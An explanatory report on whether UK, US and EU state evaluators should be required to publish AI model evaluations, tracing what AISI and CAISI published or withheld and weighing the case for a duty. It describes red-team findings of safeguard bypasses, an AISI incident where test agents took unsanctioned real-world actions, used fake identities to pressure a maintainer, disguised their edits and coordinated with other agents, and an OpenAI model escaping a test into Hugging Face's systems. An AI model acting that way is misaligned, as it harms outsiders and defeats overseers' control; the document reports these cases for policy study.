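# Should governments have to publish their evaluations of AI models, whether or not the developer agrees?

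## How governments test AI models and what a duty to publish would mean

Since 2023 several governments have set up state evaluators, bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They mainly produce evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might measure how far a model gets in breaking into a simulated company network, or whether people do better at a risky technical task with the model than with an internet search. Much of this testing happens before release, on models that developers lend to the government, and the public sees only part of the results. The dispute is over whether the law should require governments to publish their findings even when the developer objects.

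*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), said that a test gives a snapshot of a model's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and that the science was too young to certify any system as safe. A bad result also does not block a release in Britain. The trade association techUK (2024) pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that the developer decides whether to put the model on the market.

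### Three state evaluators

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. AISI tested 30 models in its first two years, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), but no statute gives it a right of access to models. The government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Beyond that, it depends on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observed. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the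 House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order of 29 September that, according to the US Department of Commerce, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is meant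 to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all cyber, biological and chemical ones. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. A separate White House framework for testing models' hacking ability is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

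The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models, those that can serve many purposes, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can evaluate a model to check that the developer obeys the Act or to investigate a serious risk. The Act lets the Commission demand access for these evaluations, whereas the British and American evaluators ask developers for it.

### From access agreement to report

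A government that wants to test an AI model before its release usually starts with an access agreement, a contract or memorandum under which the developer gives a state evaluator access to the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements cover tests before and after release and allow for testing in classified settings.

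AISI does much of its work before the model arrives. Staff write up the risk they are worried about, the tasks, the scoring and the general form of the claims they expect to make, and they have a draft report ready for approval before they start testing. AISI calls this preregistration, a term from medical research, but its stated aims are speed and quality control, not creating a public record. It also gives each company and each testing exercise a code name, and restricts information to staff who need it.

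The testers ask the developer for much more access than a customer gets. They want the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They also want to switch safeguards off and on, train the model further, and talk to the company's own testers. They ask for this because a tester who sees only refusals learns how good the refusals are, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. American developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI for the same purpose.

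Most of the testing covers four areas. For cyber security, AISI often sets "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. For chemical and biological misuse, testers can ask the model long sets of questions and grade its answers against experts' marking schemes, or run studies comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools. For autonomy, they test whether a model can carry out a chain of actions by itself in ways that might limit human oversight. To test safeguards, they try to make the released version of the model do what its developer has forbidden.

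Lack of time limits all of this testing, because a developer with a launch date may not be able to wait several weeks. In 2024, AISI described an ideal schedule that it was still working towards. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability could justify several weeks with outside experts and human trials.

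The developer gets the results before release, so that it can still fix a weak safeguard. The public sees them last, if at all, and even the developer may not see everything. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that touch on national security. Findings also circulate within government. Officials from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through a joint task force. In Britain, AISI can write directly to the prime minister. It did so on 29 November 2026, and the prime minister's office published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day.

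### Who tested what, and who reported it

"The government tested the model" can describe several quite different situations.

An evaluator needs no access agreement to test a model that anyone can use, and the developer has no obvious way to stop it. AISI's first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), came from models already on the market. CAISI's 2026 reports covered Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. But testing a public model can still involve access that the public doesn't have. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models, and they tested the closed American ones with safeguards disabled, which the public versions don't allow.

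For a pre-deployment evaluation, one done before the model's public release, the evaluator relies on access that the developer could have refused. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, so publishing a full list would have revealed upcoming products to competitors. The findings may also not apply to the released model. As Hurel and colleagues note, evaluators typically test a development checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. A finding that is accurate for that version can therefore be wrong for the one that customers later use.

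Sometimes the public learns about a government test only from the developer. OpenAI described in a blog post, which CyberScoop reported on, how the British and American institutes had studied its products. Such accounts can be honest, but the developer chooses which findings to include and how to word them, and readers cannot compare the account with the government's evaluation unless the government publishes it.

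Governments also publish their own reports, some of which are unflattering to companies whose cooperation they depend on. A September 2026 evaluation on AISI's publications page found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on the software that other software relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Under a duty to publish, an evaluation of any model would normally end in a government report like this one.

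### How much to disclose

Governments can publish more or less of an evaluation. At a minimum, they disclose only that a test took place. In early 2024 the British government announced that it had tested a model before release, and AISI repeated this in May without giving the results. A government can go further and publish the headline result, in a sentence or a paragraph on what the testers found. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of tests into general trends, so readers learn more about the field than about any one product.

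The next level adds method and scores, as in the 21 pages of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Kimi K3 report shows how much a summary can omit without them. AISI's one-line summary on its website states, correctly, that the model trails the leading American ones on cyber capability. On a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. But the scores also show that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the account of the method adds that the simulated network had no active defenders. Somebody responsible for a small firm's computers would want to know all of this.

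The last level is full data, which means the individual tasks, the prompts, the model's answers and the records of each run. With these, an outsider could check the scoring or repeat the test. The Kimi K3 report does not go this far, since it uses private benchmarks as well as public ones. Developers can train for a published test, and AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* cites the risk of manipulation as the reason for keeping the institute's methods confidential. But secrecy about methods also has drawbacks. When CAISI announced its agreements in May 2026, the former White House cyber official Devin Lynch wrote in a comment quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that the centre would have to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with.

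### Three vetoes

Under its policy, AISI aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". Three parties could use that wording to keep a finding from the public.

Developer consent means a developer's power, by contract or custom, to approve, edit or stop publication of findings on its model. AISI's 2024 account of its methods describes reporting to companies before release and mentions no right for them to approve what the institute publishes. A company may hardly need a written right, because where access is voluntary, it can respond to an unwelcome report by refusing access to its next model.

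The security services have a stronger claim, because a good description of how a model helps an attacker may also help attackers. They can also influence what is published before a test begins, through the choice of where to run it, because results from a classified facility are subject to the rules on classified information. CAISI's public mandate refers to unclassified evaluations, but its May agreements provide for classified ones, and NIST says the centre has close partnerships with the intelligence community.

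The government itself may also hold back a finding because it is awkward for a minister, a trade negotiation or a favoured industry. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and that the centre's staff had begun giving the White House informal reports, although NIST's publication list includes an August assessment of a Chinese model. Critics in the same story feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Governments can also withhold information about the testing itself. Cybersecurity Dive noted that NIST had removed its press release on the May agreements from its website, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September.

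Outsiders can't tell which of the three vetoes blocked a report, because in each case nothing is published. A law that removed only the developer's veto would leave the other two in place.

### What the law would have to settle

A publication duty legally requires the state evaluator to publish its findings by a set time, regardless of what they show or who objects. It binds the developer only indirectly. Its effect would depend on how much the law requires the evaluator to disclose and how soon. Few companies would have trouble with a yearly list of completed tests, but most would have trouble with the publication of methods and scores on the day of release, as would the evaluators, who have little time.

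Almost any version of a duty to publish would need an exception that lets the government withhold some information, most obviously details that would help an attacker and trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A wider exception leaves more room for selective disclosure, which means publishing some findings and not others because of what they show or whom they concern. An institute that published a randomly chosen third of its evaluations would not be disclosing selectively, because the published third would be a fair sample even though most of the work stayed private.

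Outsiders can detect selective publication only if they know which evaluations are missing. A public register would show them by listing every evaluation once it has begun and before anyone knows the results. AISI's internal preregistration already contains much of what an entry would need, so reluctance to disclose it is a bigger obstacle than the paperwork, particularly for models that the public does not yet know exist.

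Supporters of a general duty want the government to publish every evaluation by a fixed date, even if the developer objects, because the public cannot judge the models or their testers from selected results alone. Supporters of developer consent want it to publish only what the company agrees to, because the company provides its model voluntarily and might otherwise stop. Those who put security first would send all findings to ministers, security agencies and the developer, but withhold dangerous ones from everyone else, whatever the developer prefers, because hostile readers would learn from them.

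## What governments have published and withheld since 2023

Neither the British government's evaluator, AISI, nor its American counterpart, CAISI, publishes a list of its tests. Outsiders have to estimate how much they have withheld by comparing the totals that officials occasionally mention with the reports on government websites. AISI tested 30 models in its first two years, and by the end of 2025 it had published evaluations of five named models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and had published about five reports on named models. These comparisons are rough, and they don't show which government is more open, because AISI's total counts models and CAISI's counts evaluations.

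### British reports up to 2025

AISI produced its earliest results as demonstrations for the international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It described them in February 2024, in the document where it set its policy of publishing "a select portion" of its results. In one project, testers using simple prompts got past models' safeguards immediately. In another, researchers gave language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI did not name the models, and it warned that it had designed the demonstrations to inform a broad audience and did not regard them as robust research.

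UK AISI's first technical report, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), covered five language models that the public was already using, although AISI had by then also started testing leading companies' models before deployment. The report did not name the five models, so a company choosing between AI products could not use the results, and no developer had to answer for weak ones.

The first reports on named models came more than nine months after AISI announced its pre-deployment tests. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, and another of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

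Eleven months then passed before UK AISI announced another evaluation of a named model. It published a lot in the meantime, but most of it was about methods or AI in general. Its blog for those months includes a benchmark for whether models can replicate themselves, a study of people using chatbots for political information, and several tools for other testers. On 26 November 2025 it published alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. These evaluations look for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend.

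The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed on 18 December 2025. The government said in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that it was publishing the report to strengthen transparency and improve public understanding. It also said that AISI's evaluation findings informed its everyday dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Those groups could learn of problems in a particular product, while the public mostly read about trends across the field.

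### More named models in 2026

AISI named models much more often in 2026. In April it published a cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. AISI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. Around the end of the month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

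In July, AISI compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out later in July, and the report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks followed on 28 September.

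AISI put almost a hundred posts on its blog between February 2024 and late October 2026. Eight of them present evaluations of models named in the title or summary, and five of those are from 2026. Together they cover 11 models. AISI may name others inside its technical papers, so these counts are minimums. All five 2026 reports are about hacking. None is about chemical or biological misuse, which AISI also tests for.

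AISI's 2026 reports cover products of Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones, so a developer's nationality doesn't explain which models AISI names. AISI also published the Mythos Preview results while most people could not use the model, so it doesn't name only models that are already on general sale. It has given no total for the tests it ran in 2026, so the public can't tell whether it published a larger share of its work that year or simply did more testing.

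### An incident in AISI's own tests

In August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* described a failure of the institute's own during an exercise to compare two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks). Staff ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in total. To measure the most the models could do, they gave the AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

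On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, the agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer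 rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Customers cannot buy the models in the form that AISI tested, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that the task had no legitimate solution. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still behaved this way. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

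UK AISI published the report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. It named both models and admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. No law required the institute to publish any of this. The institute said it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it, and in October it published posts about its security changes and why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

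The episode shows that a state evaluator can publish quickly about a named model when the news is bad for everyone involved. It is weaker evidence that AISI would volunteer other bad news, because this incident would have been hard to hide. The agent had acted on a public website, and AISI had to tell GitHub and the others affected. The GPT-6 Astra report is better evidence of that, because the model's attacks happened only in simulations and nobody outside would have noticed them.

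### American reports and the figure of 40

The American record also begins with the two joint reports of late 2024. NIST had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The joint reports therefore disclosed more than the agreements required.

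After the institute became CAISI in June 2025, all the evaluations it published were of Chinese models. NIST lists a September 2025 evaluation of several DeepSeek models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the centre judged that this model, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026. The centre's job, as NIST defines it, also includes assessing American systems.

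NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but did not say that all of them had been published. Some later accounts treated them all as public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credited CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

At least five reports on named models had come out by then. Two were the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which also appear in an older NIST list, and three were the reports on Chinese models. Five of 40 would be one in eight. The share could be somewhat higher, because NIST did not explain how it counts evaluations and the 2025 report on DeepSeek covered several models. Even if each DeepSeek model counted separately, CAISI would still have kept most of its evaluations private.

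Most government evaluations remain unpublished, including any pre-deployment evaluations that CAISI did after December 2024. Protecting unreleased products can explain this secrecy only until the models are released, and NIST lists no later reports on American models.

### The exercise that NIST never reported

NIST also tests AI outside CAISI, and at least one of those exercises produced a finished report that nobody published. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of NIST's ARIA programme, which worked on it with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the case, based on an investigation by WIRED.

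The researchers red-teamed four products, which means they deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses. The products were Meta's language model Llama, an AI modelling platform from Anote, Synthesia's software for making video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The researchers worked through the risks in NIST's own guidance on generative AI, such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot.

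The researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, would give information about joining terrorist groups if the user asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The researchers also found some of the risk categories in NIST's guidance too vague to use. The total of 139 doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were, since it counts methods of every kind across four very different products. The report might have shown how serious they were, and might also have helped NIST improve its guidance.

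People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the new administration's hostility to diversity work had blocked it. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention from these risks to those involving weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so these explanations are all unofficial.

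None of them involves an objection from a company. Company representatives attended the exercise, so vendors could see some of the weaknesses while their customers could not. In July 2025 the administration called for this type of red-teaming in its AI action plan, but the report on the exercise stayed unpublished.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved part of the government's model testing into a classified process. The Federal Register published it on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives the main responsibility to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

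Under section 3, the agencies had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order directs them to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it neither requires nor forbids publication. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so the order gives no direct reason to keep a chemical or biological evaluation secret.

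The same section orders the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements, including on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

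The nondisclosure requirements might protect only the model and the company's technical secrets, so the government could still publish its own scores. Or they might also cover whatever the government learns by testing, which would let developers use the contract to block publication of the findings. The order leaves the choice to the agencies. Outsiders cannot check what the agencies chose, because in September the White House had still not released the framework, which is now the subject of a lawsuit.

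The order is also unclear about who controls the sharing of assessments. It says the NSA director shall make "such a determination", in consultation with other officials. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The phrase more naturally refers to deciding which models count as covered, since section 3 uses "determine" only for that. If Budd is right, a single intelligence official controls how widely the results are shared outside government.

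### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised his story. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among those who gave the instruction. The officials described it as a pause while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

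The halt reportedly came because officials had become more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The sources also described a struggle over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Rivalry between offices may therefore also have contributed to the halt.

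The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. No account suggests that a developer asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Budd objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the order's security aims but wanted CAISI to be able to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

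Also in June, the government acted against an American model but published little of its evidence. Anthropic disabled Fable 5, which it had just released, after a security directive from the White House. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Ramkumar said officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics were known. Whether or not CAISI's tests played a part, customers lost access to the model because of a finding they could not examine.

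### Whether the halt still stands

CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after finishing the work. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release. NIST also lists an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. The first two reports appeared before the agencies' 1 August deadline for carrying out section 3. NIST has not said whether officials had relaxed the pause or it had never applied to Chinese models.

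Both July reports cover the kinds of danger that reportedly led to the halt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The Kimi K3 report also contains results for closed American models with their safeguards disabled. The centre could argue that anyone can download GLM-5.2 and discover its findings independently, but that argument does not apply to the results for the closed models.

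The text of the Kimi K3 report does not name those American models. In one test, UK AISI and CAISI asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

CAISI's successor also still publishes work on testing methods. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, dated 24 November 2026, it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The ABC News report that the centre had stopped publishing its research therefore cannot be true of all its work, but it is consistent with the absence of reports on American models.

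As of December 2026, the halt does not block all public reports. It may still apply to American models, since nobody has announced its end and no evaluation of an American model has appeared since June. But this can't be confirmed from the public record, because CAISI had already gone almost 18 months without publishing such an evaluation when the halt began.

### The record by evaluator

The table counts reports on named models up to late October 2026 for AISI and early December for CAISI. Both rows include the three joint reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3.

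| Evaluator | Tests known | Reports published | Models named | Who could block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | 30 models in its first two years; no total for 2026 | Eight on named models, one on five unnamed models, one pooled trends report and one incident report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview; o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra; GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The incident report adds Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI itself, ministers and security agencies; developers informally, by refusing access to later models |
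| CAISI and the institute it replaced (US) | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; no later total | At least five on named models by May 2026 and eight by December | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; several DeepSeek models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | The White House, the Department of Commerce and security agencies; developers informally, by refusing access to later models |
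| NIST's ARIA programme (US) | One exercise on four systems, October 2024 | None on this exercise | None by NIST; the press named Llama and products of Anote, Synthesia and Robust Intelligence | NIST, the Department of Commerce and the White House |
| Classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 (US) | Unknown | None known | None known | The NSA and the other agencies in charge; possibly developers, through nondisclosure terms |

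## The case for publishing every evaluation

Supporters of a publication duty rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Campaigners, politicians and former officials each supply parts of it. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. The public pays for government evaluations and bears much of the risk from the models.
2. People who pay for a safety test and bear the risk it measures have a right to know the result, and the product's maker cannot give up that right for them.
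3. Users, insurers, other governments and researchers would make better decisions if they had the results.
4. If the tested company can influence which findings come out, the published findings will mislead readers even when each one is accurate.
5. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill will soften or hold back bad news for as long as it has the choice.
6. With narrow exceptions for dangerous details and genuine trade secrets, publication does less harm than secrecy.

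The conclusion is that the law should impose a publication duty.

The public's right to know is a moral claim. No experiment could refute it, though someone might reject it by arguing that a company lending its property may set conditions. Evidence from medicine and AI can help to answer the factual questions of who pays and who bears the risk, whether outsiders need the results, whether selective publication misleads them, and whether evaluators soften their reports. Comparing the harms requires both a factual estimate of how many developers would stop lending their models and a moral judgement about how much lost testing a complete public record would be worth.

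### Precedents in medicine and aviation

The argument comes mostly from medicine. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), first adopted in 1964, sets out ethical principles for medical research on people. Under it, researchers have a duty to make negative results public as well as positive ones. Part of the reason is that they owe it to their volunteers. Someone who takes an unproven drug in a trial accepts a risk so that others can learn whether it works, and others can't learn this if the results are never made public.

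In January 2013 the writer Ben Goldacre, the medical journal BMJ and several research organisations launched AllTrials, a campaign to make researchers act on that principle. They estimated that researchers had never reported the results of more than half of all clinical trials, according to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*. They wanted researchers to register every trial, past and present, and to report its full methods and a summary of its results, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Ensuring greater transparency through the AllTrials campaign*. They warned in a petition, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that missing results led to bad treatment decisions and unnecessary repeat trials. Lane's *Supporting AllTrials to encourage the registration and reporting of all clinical trials* reports that about 95,000 people and 750 organisations, most of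 them patient groups, joined the campaign.

An AI version of the AllTrials campaign would ask for a register of evaluations, with the methods and scores of each. It would not need the full data from every run.

The medical case applies only partly to AI. Most AI evaluations have no volunteers, apart from studies that compare people working with and without a model's help, so any obligation is to the people whom the released model might harm. Another difference is that a drug company has to run trials to sell a drug, whereas a British or American AI developer can decline a government test and release its model anyway. But the government already has the findings of its own evaluations, so a duty to publish them would not require getting them from a company.

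Air accident investigation is a closer precedent for publishing without consent. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the state that investigates a crash must make its final report public, if possible within a year. The countries involved, including the one where the manufacturer designed the aircraft, can comment on a draft but cannot block publication. The rules also restrict the release of cockpit recordings, and an AI law would need a similar exception. But crash investigators have legal powers to examine the wreckage, and the accident is public knowledge. An AI evaluator may be relying on the developer to lend it a model whose existence is still secret.

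The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public, according to ABC News. It buys the cars from dealers, so it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. That makes crash testing a good precedent for evaluations of AI models already on sale, but a weaker one for evaluations before release.

### The public's claim to the results

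The public pays for the tests, though not very much. In 2026 a government loan raised CAISI's funds to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Public funding alone is a weak reason to publish the results. Taxpayers also fund tax audits and intelligence reports, which governments keep confidential. AI developers contribute to the tests too, by lending their models and their staff's time.

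The public has a better claim to see evaluations because it bears some of the risk. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dozens of groups wrote about an OpenAI model that had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI did not notice for a week. The groups argued that such risks should not fall mainly on "the public, downstream organizations, or critical infrastructure".

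Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. A customer might accept a risk in return for a service, but people and companies in Hugging Face's position have not, and a developer and a government cannot accept it for them. The incident supports the premise that outsiders bear some of the risk, but it is not evidence that publishing government evaluations would have prevented the intrusion, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

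### Who would use the results

When a product built on an AI model fails, the business that built it may have to work out why. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in August 2026 that government evaluations should help with this. A public evaluation gives a second opinion on the developer's safety claims, so a business that has read it can better tell whether the fault was its own or the model's. The institute also asked whether a developer could still be liable for damage if the government had approved its false safety claim. Insurers would have a similar interest, because they would have to estimate how often a model causes losses before pricing a policy on it.

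Security staff need the results too. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) pointed out that many of the professionals who defend American infrastructure would not learn what the classified tests found. Hickok, who leads the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, added that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. A country without its own evaluator would have to trust either the NSA or the developer.

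The most detailed proposal comes from Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American centre in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) called for a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. The reports would cover what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Federal agencies could then require sellers to supply evidence from these tests. Taylor cites as a precedent a NIST programme that has validated cryptographic products since 1995 and created a market for trustworthy ones.

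These readers need different amounts of detail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes a public summary covering the scope, main findings, evaluators' access, limitations and recommendations. That would be enough for many buyers, but a researcher checking the scoring would need more. The need for results is therefore a much stronger argument for a duty to publish something useful about every evaluation than for a duty to publish everything.

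A columnist at Semafor compared secret AI testing to secret drug approvals and car-safety tests, but thought the government did not yet have much worth hiding. If the tests are that immature, readers could put too much trust in a published score. An evaluator can reduce this risk by stating the limits of its tests, as AISI and CAISI already do in some reports. Keeping the scores secret doesn't remove the risk, because officials and developers also act on them.

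### Filtered and softened findings

Accurate reports can give a false picture if only some of them are published. Suppose a state evaluator tests 20 models and finds serious weaknesses in ten. If it publishes all ten good results but only two of the bad ones, readers will see weaknesses in two of 12 models, or 17%, when the true share is 50%. Researchers in medicine and social science have measured this kind of distortion.

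In the clearest known cases of blocked publication, the June 2026 halt and the shelved NIST exercise, the decision reportedly came from officials. Supporters of mandatory publication usually blame the tested company for the filtering, but these cases suggest that officials filter evaluations too. A duty to publish would therefore have to bind officials as well as companies.

The premise about softened findings has less evidence and relies mainly on incentives. A senior British official, Emran Mian, told a parliamentary committee that the government tested models itself partly because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Taylor made a related objection to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the leading AI companies would fund. Taylor argued that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured". But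 Taylor gave no example of a government evaluator that had softened a finding, and AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks is a counterexample. Softening would be hard to see from outside, though, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

A legal duty to publish might help an honest evaluator resist pressure from developers. While publication is voluntary, a developer can treat every critical report as an unfriendly choice and try to talk the evaluator out of publishing it. If the law requires the report, the evaluator can't agree to withhold it. The developer could still refuse access to its next model, but it would gain less by singling out one report or one official.

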